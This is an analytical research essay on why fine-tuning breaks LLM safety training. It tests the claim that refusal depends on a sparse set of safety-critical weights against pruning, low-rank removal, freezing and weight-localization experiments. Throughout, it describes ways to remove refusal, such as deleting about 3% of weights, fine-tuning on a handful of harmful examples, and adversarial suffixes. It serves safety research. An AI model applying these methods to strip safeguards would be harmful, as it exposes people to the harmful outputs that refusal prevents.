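# Does the sparsity of safety-critical weights explain why fine-tuning breaks safety training?

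## Safety training, fine-tuning and the claim that safety sits in few weights

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, while still answering ordinary questions. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers mostly use two methods to turn the pre-trained model into a chat model that behaves this way. In instruction tuning they train it on written examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback they reward it for answers that people prefer.

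Anyone who can train the model a little further can remove much of this refusal, sometimes by accident. Researchers have been trying to find out why since 2023. One influential explanation is that safety breaks easily because it depends on a very small part of the model.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each piece of the input text becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks multiply vectors by weight matrices, which are tables of numbers learned in training. An attention block has four of these matrices, and an MLP block has two or three. Each block adds its output to the vector it received,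 so a later layer can reinforce or cancel what an earlier layer added.

A weight is a single number in one of these matrices, and a neuron is usually a whole row or column. Boyi Wei, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote the paper at the centre of the debate, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their "safety-critical neurons" are safety-critical weights.

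Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small new dataset. Write $\theta$ for all the weights of the safety-trained model, and suppose the dataset has $m$ examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$, a user message $u_i$ and a wanted answer $a_i$. Fine-tuning looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the wanted answers most likely:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

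No term in this objective rewards the model for keeping its old behaviour, so refusal survives only if the examples happen not to disturb it.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The common alternative, which needs fewer computing resources, is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains an added term $BA$, so the model uses $W_0 + BA$. $B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ caps the rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions in it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 16$, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the original matrix.

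Safety training also changes weights, and some evidence suggests that the change can be small and spread across many weights. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Andrew Lee, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-medium, a small and old model, to produce less toxic text. They used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred continuations and lowers that of rejected ones. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet every parameter vector kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier value. The MLP vectors that promote toxic words remained intact. Many tiny shifts across the layers added up to an offset that kept the running vector away from the region where those toxic vectors activate.

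Toxicity in GPT-2 is quite different from refusal in a modern chat model. Also, even if safety training spreads its changes across many weights, the resulting behaviour can still depend on a few, including ones that training barely changed.

### How researchers score refusal and utility

The usual measure of lost safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get past the model's refusal. Studies define success differently. Wei and colleagues give the model 100 harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset and count a success whenever the reply contains no stock refusal phrases. Others use a second language model to judge whether the reply is actually harmful.

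How often a model refuses and how often its replies are safe are different quantities. Jungseob Lee, Dongyub Jude Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, scored 91,090 replies to harmful prompts with a check for recognised refusal phrases and with the safety classifier Llama-Guard. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 replies, and in 92% of those disagreements Llama-Guard rated the reply safe although it contained no recognised refusal phrase. A model that rambles or lectures can therefore count as broken under the phrase check but safe under Llama-Guard.

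Utility is the model's general ability, measured by accuracy on ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues average accuracy over six question-answering and reasoning tests, on which the intact Llama2-7B-chat scores 0.58. They need this measure because a model too damaged to write a sentence also fails to refuse, and that failure would not be a finding about safety.

### The fact to be explained

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) set off this research with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories of prohibited use, had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and reported the share graded 5, the most harmful. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The Llama model's fine-tuning took five gradient steps, whereas its safety training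 had used thousands or millions of data points.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, though less. One pass over Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made things worse, so the effect depends partly on the training settings and not only on the content of the examples.

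Fine-tuning also breaks safety training in newer models. Jungseob Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six models from four families on 100 harmful examples, and refusal rates fell from 0.91–1.00 to 0.00–0.06. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that full fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. General ability fell much less, though the loss on Llama was not trivial. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, dropped from 68.6 to 55.0 on Llama and from 74.3 to 69.7 on Qwen.

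But when Guo and colleagues used LoRA on the same 100 harmless examples, ASR stayed at 2.4% and 4.5%. With 5,000 examples, it rose to 44.8% on the Llama model but only 9.1% on Qwen. LoRA doesn't prevent the damage when the data are harmful. The six models that lost nearly all refusal in Jungseob Lee and colleagues' experiments were fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. So a little fine-tuning generally breaks safety when the data are harmful, but when the data are harmless, the effect depends on the training method and the number of examples. A good explanation should account for that difference too.

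### The explanation and its four links

Wei and colleagues found that about 3% of weights matter for refusal but not for general ability. They write that this sparsity "may help explain" why fine-tuning compromises safety so easily, and they hedge again in their conclusion with "may explain". Later summaries tend to drop the "may". Researchers have also extended the idea beyond individual weights. Guo and colleagues describe a line of research according to which a very small number of neurons, layers and directions control safety behaviour.

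As a causal argument it has four links:

1. There is a small safety-critical region, a set of weights, neurons, layers or directions specially responsible for refusal, and researchers can find it.
2. Refusal depends on that region. Without it the model complies with harmful requests but otherwise works.
3. Fine-tuning breaks refusal by acting on that region.
4. Fine-tuning does this easily because the region is small.

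Wei and colleagues mostly tested whether the safety-critical region exists and whether refusal depends on it. The claim that fine-tuning breaks safety training by changing this region goes further, and the claim that the region's small size makes this easy is an inference that a reader could doubt while accepting every measurement in the paper.

"Acting on that region" also covers two nearly opposite mechanisms. The overwriting claim is that fine-tuning changes the safety-critical weights themselves, and refusal fails because they no longer hold the values it depends on. This is the more obvious reading, and Guo and colleagues find a version of it in earlier work, where a few harmless-looking examples produce gradients that conflict with safety and overwrite the relevant parameters.

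The bypass claim is that fine-tuning leaves the safety-critical weights working but builds a route around them. Wei and colleagues suggested this after freezing the critical weights mostly failed to stop the damage. They reasoned that new routes could easily get around the weights because they are sparse. They credit the idea to Andrew Lee and colleagues, but that group's GPT-2 experiment showed safety training bypassing a toxic capability left over from pre-training, rather than fine-tuning bypassing safety. It is a reasonable guess by analogy that later fine-tuning bypasses safety in the same way, but the guess needs its own evidence.

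A small safety region would leave fine-tuning few weights to spoil in the overwriting version of the argument, or few to get around in the bypass version. Switching between the versions whenever an experiment goes badly makes the argument impossible to refute, so it helps to say in advance which one is meant.

### Few weights or few directions

"Small" is ambiguous as well. A region is sparse if it contains few weights. It is low-rank if a few directions describe it, and then it may involve every weight in the matrix. A rank-one LoRA update on a tiny matrix shows the difference:

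$$BA=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2\\2&2&4\\3&3&6\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row is a multiple of $(1, 1, 2)$, and multiplying this matrix by any vector gives a multiple of $(1, 2, 3)$. The update therefore has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have, yet none of its nine entries is zero. The 3 by 3 identity matrix has six zeros but full rank. At 4,096 by 4,096, the identity matrix still has full rank with only about 0.02% of its entries nonzero, while a rank-one matrix can have no zero entries at all.

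Besides the 3% of weights, Wei and colleagues report that about 2.5% of ranks are safety-critical, which means fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in a matrix. The figure for ranks is not evidence that safety sits in few weights, because removing even one direction from a matrix usually changes all of its weights. This also matters for defences, because if a direction is spread evenly over a matrix, an update that leaves a chosen 3% of the weights unchanged can still have about 97% of its squared length along that direction.

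### What would count against each link

If a model has a safety region, different searches for it should find roughly the same components. One test is to run the search on several sets of harmful questions and compute the intersection over union of the results, which is the number of components found in every search divided by the number found in at least one. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) applies this measure to regions made of weights, neurons, layers or LoRA weights. Low overlap would suggest that the region found depends partly on the dataset or the method. It would not quite rule out small safety regions, since a model could have several interchangeable ones, but then no single region would be responsible for safety.

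Dependence is easier to test, because researchers can ablate the region by setting its weights to zero. The claim fails if the model still refuses, if utility collapses along with refusal, or if removing a random set of weights of the same size does as much damage.

To test the claim that fine-tuning acts on the region, researchers need to test overwriting and bypass separately. It would be evidence against overwriting if refusal disappeared while the critical weights were frozen at their original values, or if restoring those values after an attack did not bring refusal back. Bypass predicts both results, so it is harder to refute. It would be evidence against bypass if the region's output had changed in the damaged model while its weights had not, for instance because earlier layers now feed it different inputs. The region would then have stopped doing its job, so there would be nothing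 to bypass. A failed freeze alone cannot establish bypass, because refusal could also disappear if the researchers had frozen the wrong weights.

The step from smallness to fragility is the least tested of the four, and it is puzzling if fine-tuning breaks safety by overwriting the safety weights. Max Springer, Chung Peng Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that in a space of billions of parameters, an update for an unrelated task should be nearly perpendicular to any small set of safety directions, and so should leave safety intact. Similarly, for sparse regions, an update that favours no particular weights puts on average only 3% of its squared length on a given 3% of them. Smallness alone therefore means that an unrelated update changes the region less. For overwriting to work, the region must also be unusually sensitive, or something must steer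 fine-tuning towards it, and that extra fact would be much of the explanation.

Wei and colleagues propose that sparsity could measure how brittle a model's safety is, which implies that models with larger safety-critical regions should need more fine-tuning examples before they stop refusing. The direct test would be to compare models whose regions differ in size. If they stop refusing after the same number of examples, or if fine-tuning doesn't damage other abilities that rest on equally few weights, then sparsity doesn't explain why fine-tuning breaks safety training. Wei and colleagues could not run that comparison across model families because few strongly safety-trained models were publicly available, and they worked only with the 7B and 13B versions of Llama2-chat.

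## How safety-critical weights are found and what happens when they are removed

Wei and colleagues looked for the smallest set of weights that a chat model needs for refusals and little else. They scored every weight for how much it matters to refusals and how much it matters to ordinary answers. Then they set the weights that ranked high only for refusals to zero and measured what each of the two Llama2-chat models could still do.

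Both scores are calculated from example text, using 128 sampled pairs of prompt and reply for each. The refusal examples are the 7B model's replies to 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, with another 100 instructions kept for testing. The ordinary examples are instructions and answers from a cleaned version of Alpaca, with anything related to safety filtered out. A short version of the refusal data, containing only the opening judgement ("I am sorry" and the like), worked about as well as the full replies. This suggests the search mostly picks up whatever makes the model open with a refusal, which is narrower than safety as a whole.

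### Scoring single weights

The main score is SNIP. It uses the loss $\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(x_{\text{response}} \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$, which is low when the model finds the reply likely. The score of a weight $W_{ij}$ on a dataset $D$ is

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\bigl|\,W_{ij}\cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}(x)\,\bigr|$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero moves it by $-W_{ij}$, so the product estimates how far the loss would move if the slope stayed constant all the way. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient on a refusal is −0.2. Zeroing it would raise the loss by about 0.1, which multiplies the probability of that refusal by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. (Almost any single weight in a real model has a far smaller effect.)

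The absolute value discards the sign. If the gradient were +0.2, the weight would still score 0.1, although removing it would make the refusal more likely. Ignoring the sign made sense in *SNIP*, where Namhoon Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) designed the score to prune a network before training, because any connection with a strong effect on the loss, in either direction, was worth keeping. Wei and colleagues instead delete the high-scoring weights, so some of the weights they delete may have made refusal less likely.

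SNIP also estimates the effect of removing one weight while all the others stay in place, so the effect of removing thousands at once may not equal the sum of its estimates. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) gives an example with larger groups of weights. The study copied weight matrices from safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training, and copying more blocks sometimes made the hybrid refuse less.

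Wanda, the other score for single weights, needs no gradient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, multiply the size of a weight by the norm of the input it acts on:

$$I(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ collects the values that input $j$ receives across the example text. A weight of 0.1 on an input with norm 50 scores 5, while a weight of 0.8 on an input with norm 2 scores 1.6, so the smaller weight contributes more to the output. Wei and colleagues include only the values that arrive while the model processes the reply, not the prompt.

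Sun and colleagues built Wanda for compression. When they zeroed the lowest-scoring half of the weights in LLaMA-2-7B, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.7% to 56.2%. When they chose the half by weight size alone, accuracy fell to 51.1%. This is good evidence that a model can do without low-scoring weights, but weaker evidence that the weights scoring high on refusals are specific to refusing, because a weight on a large input tends to score high on any text.

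### Scoring directions

To look for directions instead of weights, Wei and colleagues devised ActSVD. Let $X_{\text{in}}$ hold the inputs that reach a matrix $W$ during the example replies. ActSVD finds the matrix of rank at most $r$ that best reproduces the outputs of $W$ on those inputs:

$$\widehat W=\underset{\operatorname{rank}\widehat W\le r}{\arg\min}\ \lVert WX_{\text{in}}-\widehat WX_{\text{in}}\rVert_F^2 = UU^\top W$$

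The columns of $U$ are the $r$ directions that carry the most output. The singular value decomposition of $WX_{\text{in}}$, a standard matrix factorization, gives them in order from most to least. Multiplying by $UU^\top$ keeps the part of the output along those directions and drops the rest. When Wei and colleagues remove a "rank", they remove the part of $W$ that produces output along one such direction.

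ActSVD and Wanda both measure the output of one matrix at a time. Only SNIP uses the model's final prediction, and it does so only through the probability of a particular reply.

### Subtracting what ordinary answers need

A refusal is also a piece of English, and a model needs most of its general machinery to write one. The weights that matter most on refusal text therefore include many that matter on all text. Wei and colleagues deal with this by set difference. In each row of each matrix they list the top $q$% of weights by safety score, $S^s(q)$, and the top $p$% by utility score, $S^u(p)$. The safety-critical weights are those on the safety list that are not on the utility list:

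$$S(p,q)=S^s(q)-S^u(p)$$

Here is one row of ten weights with invented scores.

| Weight | Safety score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| H | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| I | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| J | 0.22 | 0.15 |

With $p = q = 30$, the safety list is A, C and E, and the utility list is A, F and B. Only C and E, 20% of the row, are on the safety list but not the utility list. If $p$ rises to 50, I and E join the utility list, which leaves only C.

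Weight A has the highest safety score in the row but is left out of the region. So the procedure returns only some of the weights that refusal depends on, the ones researchers can delete without much harm to other abilities, and the number depends on $p$ and $q$. It also takes at most $q$% of the weights in any row, so it could not have found a region concentrated in a few rows or layers, even if the model had one.

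For directions, the counterpart of set difference is orthogonal projection. Let $\Pi^s$ project outputs onto the top safety directions and $\Pi^u$ onto the top utility directions. Wei and colleagues subtract

$$\Delta W=(I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\,W$$

from the original matrix. Suppose a matrix has two outputs, ordinary answers mostly use the direction $(1, 0)$, and refusals mostly use $(0.6, 0.8)$. A refusal that produces the output $(0.6, 0.8)$ lies wholly along the safety direction. The factor $(I-\Pi^u)$ strips out the part shared with ordinary answers and leaves $(0, 0.8)$. Subtracting that from the output gives $(0.6, 0)$. The component that ordinary answers use survives, and the component that only refusals use is gone.

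### What removal did to Llama2-chat

Wei and colleagues tested each altered model on the 100 held-out harmful instructions in three settings. In plain use, the model gets its normal system prompt and answers once. In the suffix setting, an attacker adds text optimized to break refusal. In the sampling setting, the attacker draws five random answers, and the attack counts as successful if any of them lacks a recognised refusal phrase. Accuracy is again the average over the six utility tasks (BoolQ, RTE, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA).

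| Model and what was removed | ASR, plain | ASR, suffix | ASR, sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 7B, 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 7B, up to 6 of 4,096 directions | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 7B, up to 96 of 4,096 directions | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 13B, 0.93% of weights | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 13B, 2.15% of weights | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

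Under attack, removing less than 1% of the weights is enough to raise ASR to about 0.9 or higher. But the intact 7B model was already somewhat vulnerable to these attacks, since its ASR fell slightly when Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the *lowest* safety scores. Testing harmful requests without an attack better isolates the effect of removal, and that effect is smaller. With 0.86% of its weights removed, the 7B model still refused 94 of 100 such requests. Breaking refusal without an attack required removing more than 2% of the weights, which also reduced accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51.

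That drop is larger than it looks, because blind guessing would score about 0.375 on these six tasks, three of which offer two choices and three of which offer four. The intact model scores roughly 0.2 above guessing, and it lost about a third of that margin in the removal that broke plain refusal. Wei and colleagues call the effect on utility mild in the paper's abstract and not significant in the version for the conference listing. "Mild" seems about right for removing directions from the 7B model, which lost most of its plain refusals and kept its accuracy, but it understates the effect of removing weights. On the 13B model, four of five settings that removed up to 120 of 5,120 directions left plain ASR between 0.30 and 0.41, and the one that raised it to 0.91 also lowered accuracy to 0.52.

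The method fails without the subtraction step. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores and ignored utility, the 7B model's accuracy fell to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Removing only the most important safety direction from each matrix lowered it to 0.38. These models also stopped refusing, but they were so damaged in general that we can learn little about safety from this.

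Probing was worse than set difference at finding the safety-critical region. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to see what information that activity contains. Wei and colleagues trained one on each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units in its attention blocks, to tell 420 harmful instructions from 420 harmless ones. About half the probes had an accuracy above 0.95, and the worst reached 0.78. But when they removed between 10 and 300 of the heads with the most accurate probes, the resulting models always had a lower ASR than models with the same accuracy produced by set difference.

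Information about harmfulness is apparently available almost everywhere in the model, so finding it in a head is weak evidence that refusal depends on that head. However, the comparison with set difference isn't entirely fair to probing, because removing a head deletes a whole block of weights, whereas set difference picks weights one by one. The experiment also didn't probe the MLP blocks, which *Localizing Safety Alignment* suggests matter more than the attention heads. Hybrid models with the safety-trained model's MLP weights recovered at least 2.7 times as much refusal as hybrids with only its attention weights.

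### How much of the region comes from the search

The figures of 3% and 2.5% are limits that Wei and colleagues set on how much each method could remove, not measurements of a region's size. Within those limits, they searched many combinations of thresholds for models that refused little and kept their accuracy. On the 7B model, removing six directions per matrix, or 0.15% of the total, worked about as well as removing ninety-six.

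Later work by some of the same researchers suggests even more strongly that the size of the safety-critical region depends on the search method and isn't a fixed property of the model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a version of SNIP that keeps the sign. On newer models, they removed about 2,600 times fewer weights than the original procedure for a comparable loss of refusal, though only after changing the kind of text used to compute the scores. They report an overlap of 0.02% between the two sets of weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and describe it as near zero, which may be misleading. If the figure is the intersection over union, which they use for their other comparisons, the difference in size alone limits it to about 0.04%, and 0.02% would mean that roughly half of the smaller set lies inside the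 larger one.

Searching for weights to delete can create a behaviour as well as reveal one. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained older models such as BERT on eleven language tasks by learning which weights to zero, leaving the others unchanged. The results were comparable to fine-tuning. Choosing deletions is therefore a form of training, and a thorough enough search may find a set that makes a model compliant while keeping it capable, even if refusal was never concentrated in those weights.

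This probably doesn't invalidate Wei and colleagues' findings, because Zhao and colleagues could train a separate decision for each weight, whereas Wei and colleagues tuned only two thresholds and otherwise relied on the scores to select weights. Orgad and colleagues also ran controls that the earlier paper lacked. Deleting random weights, matched to the targeted ones in number per matrix and in size, changed neither harmful output nor general ability. They then ran the same search for factual knowledge but could not isolate it, because deleting the weights behind trivia answers damaged other abilities roughly in proportion. Within the same allowed loss of utility, the search cut harmful output by 92.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 47.5% in the version without chat and safety training. These contrasts would not have appeared if the method could find a separable region for anything.

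All these controls concern the weights a model needs to write harmful replies, not the weights it needs to refuse. Randomly deleting the same number of weights probably would not destroy refusal, but a matched control for refusal weights would test this. Wei and colleagues did delete weights at random for another purpose, and once 10% were gone, accuracy fell below 0.5 and safety declined noticeably.

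The search also preserves only the abilities that researchers measure. Orgad and colleagues applied the original refusal-removal procedure to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and asked the model to explain why various requests were harmful. Its explanations were fluent but wrong. For example, it attributed the harm in a request about pirated software to the ambiguity of the phrase "pirate software". None of the six accuracy tasks would detect this problem. The deleted weights were evidently involved in reasoning about harm as well as in triggering refusals.

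### From removal to fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues say their deletions establish "necessity but not sufficiency", since keeping only the identified weights and zeroing all the others leaves no working model. Even if the region is real and refusal depends on it, many other behaviors may depend on it too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Subramani (2026) located and deleted the components behind six ordinary tasks in five models. With one of their two search methods, deleting a task's own attention heads and MLP blocks lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting those of another task. Sets of single neurons were far more specific to their tasks, which supports the fine-grained approach that Wei and colleagues chose. However, Wei and colleagues checked specificity only against their six accuracy tasks.

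*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines the aim of ablation as replacing a component's output with something that carries no information about the input. But *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that zero can be a highly unusual value inside a model and so act as a strong signal to later components. Setting weights to zero raises a similar problem, since later layers may receive vectors unlike any in their training. The use of zeros may not matter much in practice, since Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with average values instead. For safety weights, an informative variant would be to reset them to their values from before safety training.

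The largest gap is between deleting weights and fine-tuning them. Write $g_{ij}$ for the gradient of the loss on refusals and $h_{ij}$ for the gradient of the loss on the fine-tuning data. To a first approximation, zeroing a set $S$ of weights changes the refusal loss by

$$-\sum_{(i,j)\in S} W_{ij}\,g_{ij}$$

while one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes it by

$$-\eta\sum_{\text{all }(i,j)} h_{ij}\,g_{ij}$$

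The sum for deletion covers a chosen few weights and depends on how large they are, while the sum for fine-tuning covers every trainable weight and depends on where the new data push them. The two can rank the same weights in opposite orders. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a refusal gradient of 0.1 has a SNIP score of 0.05, and a weight of 0.001 with a refusal gradient of 5 has a score of 0.005, so the larger weight looks ten times as important. But if fine-tuning shifts each weight by 0.01, the refusal loss moves by 0.001 through the larger weight and by 0.05 through the smaller one, fifty times as much. Namhoon Lee and colleagues warned against confusing their SNIP score, which measures the effect of scaling a weight down towards zero, with the ordinary gradient, which measures the effect of adding a little to it.

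Removal experiments show that refusal would fail if fine-tuning disabled the safety-critical weights, but not whether fine-tuning does disable them. In one case outside safety, fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour without touching the few weights it depended on most. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) examines a handful of single weights that some models can't do without. Zeroing them in OLMo-1B multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by more than 3,600. Training only the 100 to 8,192 highest-ranked weights of this kind lowered accuracy on a science quiz from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. LoRA raised it to about 67% by changing only the attention matrices, which contain none of the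 super weights.

Refusal may or may not work this way, but its dependence on a small region seems to be more an accident of training than a necessity. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) switched off the identified neurons step by step while retraining four models to refuse, and the models learned to refuse using other parts of the network. Freezing the safety-critical weights tests more directly whether ordinary fine-tuning breaks safety training by changing them.

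## Freezing individual safety-critical weights during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning breaks refusal by changing the safety-critical weights, then a model whose safety-critical weights cannot change should keep refusing. Freezing is easy to implement. A mask $m$ holds a 1 for each frozen weight and a 0 for every other weight, and each training step becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(1-m)\odot\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

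where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The frozen weights keep their safety-trained values exactly, and the rest train as usual. Several groups have run versions of this experiment, with quite different results.

### The first freezing test

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples while freezing larger and larger shares of the weights with the highest safety scores. They measured ASR as in their removal experiments.

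| ASR after training on | 0% frozen | 9.61% frozen | 19.22% frozen | 28.83% frozen | 48.05% frozen | 67.27% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 examples | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 examples | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

After fine-tuning on 100 examples, freezing two-thirds of the model's weights preserved only five more refusals per 100 harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on 10 examples, freezing the most weights cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.53 to 0.23, a real improvement, though the intact model's ASR is close to zero.

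The frozen weights were those with the top safety scores, including many that ordinary answers also need, rather than the isolated 3% that Wei and colleagues obtained by subtracting the utility list. The percentages in the table are multiples of 9.61 because the scored matrices hold about 96.1% of the model's parameters, so the freezes correspond to the top 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70% of weights in those matrices. The isolated regions that worked best came from safety lists of the top 3 to 9%. If the same scores produced both lists, the smallest freeze already covered the isolated region and much more, so the difference between the two sets matters less. That freeze lowered ASR only from 0.53 to 0.52.

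The experiment has no control in which the same number of random weights stay frozen. Freezing 67% of the weights leaves less of the model to train, so the improvement at 10 examples could come from slower learning rather than from protecting the right weights. Wei and colleagues also don't report how well the frozen models learned from the Alpaca data. These gaps weaken only the case that freezing helps. The failures at 50 and 100 examples are still strong evidence against the overwriting claim, at least for this model and this way of choosing weights.

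### What freezing leaves free

Freezing a weight keeps its value constant, but fine-tuning can still change its effect on the reply. The weight multiplies the output of earlier layers, and later layers transform the result. Even with 67% of Llama2-7B-chat's weights frozen, about 2.2 billion weights before and after the frozen ones can still change.

Suppose a model refuses when a score $s$ is above 1, and

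$$s = v\,w\,x + c$$

Here $x$ is a signal from earlier layers that the request is harmful, $w$ is the frozen safety-critical weight, $v$ is a later weight that reads the result, and $c$ is the contribution of the rest of the network. Before fine-tuning, $x = 1$, $w = 2$, $v = 1$ and $c = 0$, so $s = 2$ and the model refuses. Fine-tuning cannot change $w$, but it can lower $v$ to 0.4, which gives $s = 0.8$, or lower $c$ to −1.5, which gives $s = 0.5$. In both cases $wx$ is still 2, but the rest of the network scales down or offsets this output, as the bypass claim describes.

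Fine-tuning can also lower $x$ to 0.4. Then $s$ is again 0.8, but $wx$ falls from 2 to 0.8. This case isn't a bypass, because the frozen weight receives too weak a signal. All these changes would look the same in the table above, which shows only that refusal fails although the weights are frozen. The table is therefore consistent with a bypass but doesn't confirm one. It also can't show that having few critical weights makes a bypass easy, since freezing more weights doesn't make refusal depend on more of them.

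Refusal can fail even when training changes none of the original weights. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, compared full fine-tuning with methods that leave those weights unchanged and train only a small addition to the model, including prefix tuning and LLaMA-Adapter. Prefix tuning trains vectors placed in front of the input to each layer, and LLaMA-Adapter trains small modules inserted between layers. Llama2-7B-chat was tested on HEx-PHI, the set of harmful instructions from Xiangyu Qi and colleagues' 2023 study. After training on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the model gave replies with the worst harm grade 16.1% of the time with full fine-tuning, 24.8% with prefix tuning and 26.4% with LLaMA-Adapter. The last two figures also come from the 2023 study. After training on Dolly, another set of everyday instructions, the figures were 18.8%, 26.5%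 and 27.9%.

Li and Kim use this comparison to argue that leaving most of a model unchanged does not protect it unless the right parts are protected. The comparison also shows that fine-tuning can damage refusal without overwriting safety-critical weights. These two methods kept every such weight frozen, whichever weights those are, and refusal suffered more than under full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning might still cause its damage by overwriting, and a freeze can't rule that out, because it shows only what training does when overwriting is blocked.

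### Looking for the new route

Finding a new route around the frozen weights requires a second search after the frozen model has been attacked. Poppi, Yong and colleagues ran such a search on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024). They trained each model for one epoch on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs in a single language, then tested it in nine languages. They counted a reply as harmful only if Llama-Guard-3 and Llama-3.1-405B both judged it harmful. Training on English data raised Qwen's rate of harmful replies from 0% to 50.8% in English, from 6.1% to 50.2% in Italian and from 0% to 48.6% in Chinese.

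Because the damage spread so easily, Poppi and colleagues suspected that the languages share the weights responsible. They looked for them with a variant of SNIP called safety information localization (SIL). It estimates how the loss changes if a weight moves to the value it has after the attack, instead of to zero:

$$\text{SIL}(\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\bigl|\,(\theta_i^{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_i)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L}(x)\,\bigr|$$

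The dataset $D$ contains harmful questions with harmful answers, and the gradient comes from the intact model. This score suits the question better than SNIP because it multiplies each weight's gradient by the change fine-tuning made to that weight.

Copying the fine-tuned values of the top-scoring 20% of weights into the intact model produced about as many harmful replies as the complete attack, and the models kept most of their general ability. Ranking the weights by SNIP, or by the size of the change alone, required copying more of them for the same effect. Copying weights chosen by their scores on harmless instructions left the model safe.

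This 20% is the share of one attack's changes that must be copied to reproduce the attack, whereas Wei and colleagues' 3% is a limit on deletions. Both figures could hold in the same model, for instance if refusal depended on 3% of the weights and fine-tuning disturbed the inputs to those weights by changing many others. Still, if a simple version of the overwriting claim were true, copying the changes to a very small set of weights would have reproduced the attack, but it didn't.

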